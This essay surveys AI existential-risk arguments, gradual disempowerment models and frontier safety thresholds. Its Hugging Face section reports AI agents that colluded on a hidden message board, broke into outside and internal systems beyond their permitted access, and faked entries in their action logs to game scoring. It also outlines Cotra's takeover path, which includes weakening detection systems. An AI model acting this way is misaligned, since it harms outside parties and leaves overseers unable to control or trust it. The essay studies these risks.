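Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
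|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI with the three properties at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
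| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities in the table are multiplied like those of a chain of required steps, but an AI system would carry out very little of that chain. Premises 1 and 3 are about engineering, premise 2 is about what companies and governments want, and premise 6 is a judgment about the outcome. The 40% for premise 5 covers everything a system would have to do to win, from hiding to defeating its opponents.

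So the 5% does not mean that one takeover attempt in 20 would succeed. There might be a 95% chance that no system ever makes a serious attempt and a 5% chance that one does and wins. Or attempts might be common and almost always fail. People would see different amounts of harm along the way in these two cases, but the final percentage is the same. An attacker who fails at a step can also try again, whereas more attempts don't change whether a premise is true. If safe AI turns out to be easy to build, premise 3 will still be false after a thousand more systems are built.

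Carlsmith's figures, one of the best-known estimates of takeover risk, also imply that an incomplete disaster is more likely than a complete one. The chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage (premise 4), roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is 13.5%. The chance that this happens and humanity also permanently loses power (premise 5) is 5.4%. That leaves 8.1% for cases where AI does enormous damage and humanity recovers control. The damage would not necessarily come as a warning, since a sudden takeover would make both premises true at the same time.

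### Can anyone multiply their way to an answer?

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. It was never very stable. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations seemed most important at the time. Small changes to the premises add up quickly, so adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%. Treating the first two as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives 10%.

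The complaint about Nate Silver's forecast, which Yudkowsky first made in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, also applies to such estimates, most clearly to premise 5. If power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world would have ignored or mishandled many warnings, and the chance that the world would also fail at the next stage might be well above 40%.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman replied that all its probabilities were already conditional. Kaufman had left out alternative paths because one seemed far more likely than the others, and wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

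Carlsmith anticipated the objection and tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because Carlsmith already knew the result of the first version. Carlsmith also concedes that catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false, which makes the product a lower bound. But estimating the risk with a single question can hide how many things have to be true.

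In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Researchers must find the lethal problems early enough to solve them, the leading organisations must have enough time and recognise false solutions, and governments must not get in the way. Any one failure can lead to ruin. Soares accepts that these failures are correlated, mostly through humanity's general competence, so survival is likelier than multiplying the separate chances of success would suggest. Some successes could also make up for failures elsewhere. For example, a technical solution might be so good that even a badly run organisation could use it.

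Soares and Carlsmith describe different parts of the problem. Soares mostly lists ways for people's precautions to fail, which would give a hostile system its opportunity, and his list includes little about whether the system would then win. The commenter titotal made this objection under the post, pointing out that near-certain victory for an early rogue AI was not even a stated premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low bar. In the board game Go, only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program.

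MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) extends this answer by arguing that AI could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough to outperform humans quickly. That would make the AI's task an OR-gate. This claim is stronger than Soares's list, and the Go example gives it little support, because a Go player cannot cut the power to the opponent's computer. Outperforming people at science is also only one part of taking control from them.

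Listing many alternatives can inflate a probability estimate, just as listing many stages can shrink it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that people seldom calculate the total probability and instead just call the case "disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI had given them a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written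 reasoning.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the exercises. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's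 version made no such check, so nothing they did at Hugging Face gained them any points.

The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied to a public page. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached systems belonging to other outside parties, including a customer of the computing company Modal Labs. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it suspended some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

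Nobody stopped the attack at its height. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that seemed most important in coordinating the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then spent several days breaking further into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster before a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

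There had been earlier signs. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the main attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it tested this retrospectively, with people who knew what to look for.

#### How communication changed the odds

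Communication probably made the agents far more dangerous without making any one of them more skilled. METR concludes that together they reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even by running for a very long time. Some agents took risks that were likely to ruin their own tasks, and they did so because the results would help the others.

Suppose an attack has three required steps, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way through each step. An agent working alone completes the attack once in a million attempts, so the chance that any of the 700 succeeds is about 0.07%. If they share every discovery, one success at each step is enough for all of them. The chance that at least one agent solves a given step is

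$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 99.9\%,$$

and the chance of getting through all three is 99.7%. The real advantage would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. Still, the example shows how a jump can arise between steps and success while the ability of each agent stays the same.

### Degrees of losing control

Whether a partial failure counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by an international panel of experts, describes loss of control as leaving no clear path to regaining it, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. The stricter definition rules out a partial loss of control, but partial failures may still do harm.

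Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by distinguishing degrees of loss of control. Their organisation, Apollo Research, tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They classified 12 scenarios from earlier writing by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It falls below the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national.
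- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

By these definitions, the July incident was probably a deviation, though it took some time to contain. The categories are useful for describing events, but they are weak evidence that harm rises smoothly. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, on scales they call arbitrary, and they do not estimate how likely any scenario is. They also leave out human disempowerment, so their categories have no obvious place for a takeover that leaves everyone alive but powerless, or for a slow loss of influence without any attack.

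Where the harm might jump sharply depends more on how persistent a rogue AI is than on how much damage it does at first. Carlsmith compares a rogue AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. The damage stays limited if people can remove the AI faster than it spreads, but otherwise even a small foothold may grow into something they cannot reverse. A small difference in the AI's success can therefore make a large difference in the damage, much as a small difference in how fast a disease spreads can determine whether an outbreak dies out or keeps growing.

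Stix and colleagues describe another way gradual change could lead to sudden harm. As people give AI systems more access and authority, society may enter a "state of vulnerability", in which the systems have everything they need to cause a loss of control except a trigger. This vulnerability could build up for years without anything going wrong. The trigger could be a system with bad goals or an ordinary malfunction, so giving AI systems good goals would not remove the danger. If a trigger had a 2% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one trigger in 20 years would be about 33%.

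### What the July agents did not try to do

The incident is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the all-or-nothing view, on which AI systems do no harm until they can win. These agents failed completely at what they were trying to do, but they still harmed other companies because their methods worked even though their plan was mistaken. OpenAI also quotes some agents that found the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. If failures are often like this incident, people will see many limited ones before a disaster.

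But the waiting argument concerns a system that seeks long-term power and hides this from people, while the July agents were trying to pass a test. They did tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR studied contain faked entries. The cases the investigators found were small experiments meant to fool the scoring program. The same tampering could have misled human investigators, but the agents' written reasoning shows no intention of doing so.

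Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, thinks the incident supports both readings. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". To go the rest of the way, agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They would weaken the systems meant to detect them, draw in newer models, and gain control of the company as its staff handed over more work. Once governments and armed forces depended on AI systems, the agents could seize power by force. In August 2026, Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

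Cotra measures progress along this path by how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents have become, so being halfway does not mean that half the damage has happened or that takeover has a 50% chance. Several of the remaining steps depend on what people do, because an AI company has to keep delegating its work and an army has to come to rely on the result. However, the July agents were not trying very hard to hide, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been focused on deceiving people. A later group might do so, and there may never be another warning as clear.

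The incident does little to decide between these readings, because it is likely under both. Suppose someone thinks dangerous future systems are equally likely to fail in visible, limited ways or to wait. If they give an incident like this a 90% chance in the first case and a 70% chance in the second, seeing it should raise their belief in visible failures only from 50% to 56%.

It would be more useful to know what the agents would have done with a better opportunity, but METR had no mandate to investigate whether they would have been willing to do worse harm. Its investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

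The July agents wrote down their plans, including their doubts about whether they were allowed to do what they were doing, and this is the best reason to doubt that they were waiting for something bigger. Monitoring this kind of reasoning can catch a system while it waits, as long as the reasoning still reflects what the system will do. Without such monitoring, a fall in incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could happen either because systems had better goals or because they had become better at judging when people would catch them.

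## Can people lose control of AI by degrees?

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it. Companies, governments and individuals might each hand a few more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, without anyone intending the overall result. This looks like the most clearly gradual of the proposed routes to catastrophe, although some versions end in a sudden collapse and others reach a point after which people can no longer reverse the process.

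### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. These disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which people usually treat as social problems rather than threats to human survival. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

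Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

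The scenario doesn't quite fit the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile enough world, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. They would also require an attack on infrastructure far beyond anything on record, so this version of the accumulative route ends with an all-or-nothing attack. The scenario would be better evidence for the hypothesis if an ordinary shock could have the same effect.

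### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and cooperation, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI replaces people, the systems will depend on them less, and much of the incentive to serve them will disappear.

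One reason a state listens to its citizens is that it needs their taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 of them from people's wages and spending. If a tenth of its citizens stop work in protest, it loses 8% of its revenue. Now suppose AI companies grow until the government collects 400 units, only 20 of them from people. The same protest costs it 0.5%. The government has four times the revenue and may provide excellent services, but it has much less reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

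Governments also need people to enforce their orders, and soldiers and police sometimes refuse. Suppose that breaking up a protest takes 1,000 officers, and that 300 of the government's 1,200 officers would refuse. The protest succeeds because only 900 officers are willing to act. Machines that can do the work of 50 officers wouldn't change this outcome, but machines that can do the work of 100 would let the government break up the protest even if the same 300 officers still refused. A small improvement in the machines can therefore cause a sudden change in whether protests succeed. Different governments would reach this point at different times, so the worldwide loss of power to protest might still look gradual.

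Law and administration could change less noticeably. Politicians might still make the decisions while relying on AI to tell them what the law is, how to change it and what the change would do. If the AI's reasoning is too complex for people to check, they will need more AI to do so. Elections would continue, but they would have less effect on what the government does.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first can turn into the second gradually. If a household's income grows by 2% a year and the price of land by 5%, after 30 years the household can afford only 42% as much land as it could at the start, even though its income has risen every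 year.

### How the systems reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can do harm as easily as good. A healthy state might correct a failing economy, or a healthy culture a failing state, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

Fixing one problem can also create another. If AI takes most jobs, the state could solve the economic problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. The state could protect people from manipulative AI content, but only by gaining power over what they read and watch. Citizens could get more direct control over the state, but that would make policy more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions, including persuasive AI.

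The same connections can also protect a society. Citizens whose votes still count can tax AI companies before those companies become too powerful to tax, and people with secure incomes are harder to intimidate. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons not to assume that a society's systems will correct one another's failures, but they don't show that the harmful influences will outweigh the protective ones.

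### Harms that are worse together

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause several kinds of harm that together are much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. This is mainly because some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with the others. Inequality can lead to conflict that weakens the state, and repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guards have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is.

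Suppose a country can repair 100 units of damage a year, and each unit left unrepaired permanently reduces that capacity by one unit. The country can fully repair the damage from cyberattacks that do 60 units a year, or from disease outbreaks that do the same amount. If both happen every year, 20 units go unrepaired in the first year, so capacity falls to 80 in the second year, 40 in the third and zero in the fourth. If the two harms had totalled 100 units a year instead of 120, the country could have kept up indefinitely. Each harm varies by degree, but together they have a threshold at 100 units a year, above which the country eventually loses all its capacity to repair damage.

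Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales concedes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but sets such cases aside to focus on how things could go badly wrong. OpenAI suspended some of its training after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which is a small example of harm leading to caution. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and so does not estimate its probability.

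Bales adds that a world weakened in this way would be easier for AI systems to take over deliberately. Years of gradual change could therefore make an all-or-nothing takeover attempt more likely to succeed.

### How an ordinary shock could cause a collapse

A simple model shows how the accumulative route could end in collapse without an extraordinary attack. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100 and faces a series of shocks, each of size 40. It recovers from a shock if its resilience is greater than 40, but each shock permanently removes 5 units of resilience. It recovers from the first twelve shocks, but by the thirteenth its resilience has fallen to 40, so it collapses, although this shock is no larger than the others. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route has a similar shape, with repeated partial recoveries and a rising trend of fragility.

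The result depends heavily on how much resilience society rebuilds between shocks.

| Resilience lost in each shock | Resilience rebuilt before the next | Shock that causes the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 11th |
| 5 | 0 | 13th |
| 5 | 3 | 31st |
| 5 | 5 | none |

If AI is slightly more harmful, the collapse comes slightly sooner, so the timing changes gradually even though the collapse is sudden. But there is also a threshold in the rate of repair. A society can avoid collapse by rebuilding everything it loses, but even a small shortfall will eventually cause it to collapse.

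Real shocks vary in size. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 15, so that larger shocks are rarer, the chance that a shock exceeds resilience $R$ is $e^{-R/15}$. That is 0.1% when resilience is 100, 3.6% when it is 50 and 19% when it is 25. The risk rises smoothly as resilience falls, but people living through it see repeated recoveries and then a collapse.

Resilience could also fall faster and faster. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* gives the example of a city where organised criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police. Each success weakens the city's ability to respond, which gives the criminals more power to weaken it further. Reversing the decline would then take much less effort early on.

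### Losing the power to go back

Gradual harm, a gradual loss of the power to reverse it and a final collapse don't have to occur together. In the shock model, people may feel no worse off after the twelfth recovery than after the first, even though they have lost most of their protection. In relative disempowerment, incomes may rise throughout without any collapse, but people can no longer change course. Kulveit and colleagues still count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources towards its own ends. Whether the harm is gradual therefore depends on whether we measure living standards or influence.

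*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could irreversibly lose control of AI without an attack. Institutions that see human judgment as slow and expensive bypass it, and each time they do, they become less able to use it. People keep their votes and formal authority, but eventually lack the expertise to challenge what AI decides.

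Suppose a government agency has 100 experts who can judge an AI system's decisions, and it stops hiring because the system performs well. If a tenth of them leave each year, 59 remain after five years, 35 after ten and 12 after twenty. The agency could take back its work after five years with some difficulty, but after twenty it would have to train almost a whole new profession. Competition makes going back even harder, because a country that slows its decisions down to involve people may fall behind others that don't. No single year in this example makes the change irreversible, but reversing it becomes harder until nobody is willing or able to do it.

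### Evidence for the separate links

Most of the case for gradual disempowerment rests on arguments and historical comparisons. For the economic part, Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for human work has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. These figures show how much the economy has depended on people, but they don't show that this dependence has begun to fall.

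There is more direct evidence that AI can take over human roles in culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. The experiments on political persuasion show that chatbots can also change adults' opinions, at least for a while. But becoming attached to a machine, or changing one's mind after talking to it, falls far short of losing control over a culture.

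An older case shows how a cultural pattern can spread through machines. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. News stories and online posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the actual harm was small.

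For the state, their main evidence is the comparison with rentier states. Oil income may weaken the bond between a government and its citizens, but an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, so the comparison can't show what would happen if AI replaced them too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* also argues that delegation destroys expertise, but doesn't measure how quickly this happens.

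### Would people notice and correct course?

Jedlička's main objection is that people would fight back. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but they say little about feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, political movements and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have struck for limits on AI, protesters have gone on hunger strike, and activists have tried to corrupt the data that AI models learn from.

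Countries also differ in how they can respond to AI. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of regulation and social security may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can control how companies use AI. People would lose influence worldwide only if all these different institutions failed to prevent it. Jedlička adds that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden political change before the technology arrives, which might prevent harm but could also bring violence.

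These examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. The machine-breakers did not keep the power loom out of the textile industry, and Jedlička acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken resistance by predicting and suppressing unrest. Countries that held back on AI might also lose ground to those that didn't, and the most powerful economies would then be the ones where people have the least influence.

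The warning signs could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified projection, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first as automation increases, then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers would have little reason to protest while their pay was rising, and less bargaining power by the time it fell. Here too, a smooth increase in automation leads to a fairly sudden loss.

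*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could deal with these problems as they emerge, unlike takeovers and coups, where it may be too late to act once the danger is apparent. This objection is fair for harm that people can see and still reverse. It is less convincing for the loss of expertise or bargaining power, because people need them to respond. In the shock model, the objection depends on whether society rebuilds as much resilience as it loses, which neither side has measured.

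The history of the British monarchy gives both sides some support. The government still acts in the king's name, although he has little say in what it does, so formal authority can outlast real power by centuries. But it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to take that power from kings, which suggests that a powerful group is likely to notice its decline and fight it.

### Would aligned AI protect people?

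Another objection is that handing decisions to AI need not mean losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An *aligned* AI, roughly one that does what the people it serves want, could make better decisions for them and so increase their effective control. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake.

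Kulveit and colleagues reply that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what its users asked. Suppose ten shipping companies each ask an honest AI adviser whether to keep their human managers. Keeping them raises costs by 5%, and customers choose the cheapest company. Each adviser correctly recommends replacing the managers, and soon no company has any, even if all ten owners would have preferred an industry run by people. An adviser could help the owners negotiate an agreement to keep their managers, but the owners would have to ask for one and be able to enforce it.

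Bales adds that AI may pursue targets that are easy to measure but don't capture what people care about, such as economic growth at the cost of heavy pollution. It may also serve the narrow interests of whoever controls it. An AI system that obeys a company's owners protects them but may not protect the workers it replaces. In that case the more likely catastrophe is an extreme concentration of power, which Bales treats as a separate outcome from everyone losing control.

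### Why would the end be catastrophic?

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why nobody could recover from it. Most economies recovered after the pandemic. The claim that the damage would be permanent is therefore the weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis, and the 2040 scenario mostly assumes it.

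A peaceful loss of influence might not be bad. When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on a forum, Matthew Barnett commented that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy declined during the Industrial Revolution, for example, and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, and most people became better off. Their decline also shows that a group can own most of a country's wealth at the start of a technological revolution and still lose its influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* takes this point from the writer Beren Millidge.

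A small share of a very large economy could still be plenty. If the economy became 1,000 times larger and people owned 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as they have today. To keep it, they would need courts, police and governments to continue protecting their property after those institutions no longer depended on people.

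## How should safety thresholds treat the two kinds of harm?

When harm rises gradually, people can often learn from early damage while it is still small. If AI makes bank fraud easier, banks can learn from the first thefts which checks to strengthen. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives fraud as an example of a danger that institutions might control in this way before it did too much damage. If losses grow by 10% a month and banks take six months to respond, losses will be 77% higher when the new checks start, which is bad but survivable. When harm is all-or-nothing, the first successful attempt may be the catastrophe, so warning has to come from measuring the steps that lead up to it.

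Incidents help only if someone notices and reports them. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and entered another organisation's real systems. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, relies less on companies to report voluntarily. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

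Failed attempts can provide some warning even when the harm is all-or-nothing, but a rule that counts only deaths and losses would miss them. For example, police might find a group that has grown a dangerous biological agent and lacks only a way to spread it.

### What sets off the current rules

A threshold can depend on what a model can do, on an estimate of the harm it would cause, or on a harmful event. The table covers the biological and cyber rules as of December 2026. OpenAI's rules come from its April 2025 framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The others come from two state laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

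| Rule | What it describes | Trigger | Harm it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Meaningful help for novices making known threats | Capability | All-or-nothing |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering unaided | Capability | All-or-nothing |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger numbers of attacks, for example by automating them | Capability | Graded |
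| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack | Capability | All-or-nothing |
| Anthropic, biology, lower | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Capability | All-or-nothing |
| Anthropic, biology, upper | Replacing scarce experts throughout the development and release of a new weapon | Capability | All-or-nothing |
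| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold in this policy | None | – |
| Google, biology | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Estimate of harm | Either in theory, graded in practice |
| Google, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Estimate of harm | Graded |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Event | Single large disasters |

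OpenAI's two capability levels, High and Critical, match gradual and all-or-nothing harm fairly well. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open unprecedented ones. Existing harms, such as ransomware, usually increase gradually, but a new route often causes no harm until someone makes every part of it work.

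Capability triggers suit biological weapons because testers can measure a capability before anyone attempts an attack, but the wording still matters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticises OpenAI's thresholds as mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests. Anthropic had a similar problem with its upper biological threshold, which used to depend on whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team. Help comes in degrees, so "significantly" could set the threshold at almost any level. Anterola and colleagues report Anthropic's admission that many models already met the threshold if it was taken literally.

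Anthropic (2026) revised that threshold in May. A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model to do everything, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. This fits an all-or-nothing harm better. However, a model that can replace the specialist at every stage except one does not meet the threshold, even though a good team might manage that stage itself.

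Google's rules refer to expected harm relative to a world without generative AI. This suits graded harm, because an estimate can include thousands of small attacks as well as one large one. For biological weapons, nobody can observe most of the numbers the estimate needs, so in practice Google also has to rely on capability tests. In April 2026 it added a lower biological level, for help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Having two levels lets Google increase safeguards in stages.

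The legal definitions concern a single incident, which makes them a poor fit for fraud. US losses to AI-related scams could pass a billion dollars a year without any single case coming close to that sum. SB 53 does require developers to act before any disaster, by publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. But Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. Although the state has defined the disaster, each company decides which capabilities to treat as warning signs.

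Anthropic's missing cyber threshold shows what can follow from that freedom. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, which led to new safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network, but it crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy had none. Anthropic could have released the model widely without breaking that policy, but chose to restrict it. By October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models were blocking most cyber work. Anthropic does assess cyber attacks, using tiers, in its separate framework for complying with SB 53.

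Even a written threshold may not bind a company tightly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to keeping at least its existing protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do, but only recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic reasons that if only careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee expected this move away from hard commitments to upset some people.

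### From an acceptable risk to a capability line

In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose similar limits for AI, called risk thresholds. They recommend that companies use these to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the main basis for the decision.

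Setting the limit first makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing its own test results, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how much expected harm a model's benefits can justify, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that choice.

Misjudging the number of attempts moves a capability line less when an attack requires a chain of steps than when harm is proportional to capability. Suppose an attack has ten equally hard steps, attackers try 100 times a year, and a regulator will accept one success a year. The chance of completing the whole chain must then be at most 1%, which puts the capability line at a 63% success rate per step. If attackers actually try 1,000 times a year, the line should be at 50%, only 13 points lower. If harm were proportional to capability,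 the same error would move the line by a factor of ten.

It is much more sensitive to errors in measuring the steps. If testers report a 63% success rate per step and the true rate is 73%, attackers succeed about 4.3 times a year instead of once.

Murray and colleagues provide a fuller method for connecting capability to risk, in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and method.
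2. Break each one down into the terms of the expected-harm formula.
3. Estimate the damage without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI's contribution, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how those indicators change the numbers in the model.
6. Combine the experts' estimates and their uncertainty by simulation.

The result could be a claim such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". Murray and colleagues argue that precise claims are easier to correct than claims that use words such as "significantly". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses barely change, the risk model is flawed. Such checks help with cybercrime, where losses occur every year, but much less with biological weapons, where there are almost no attacks to check against.

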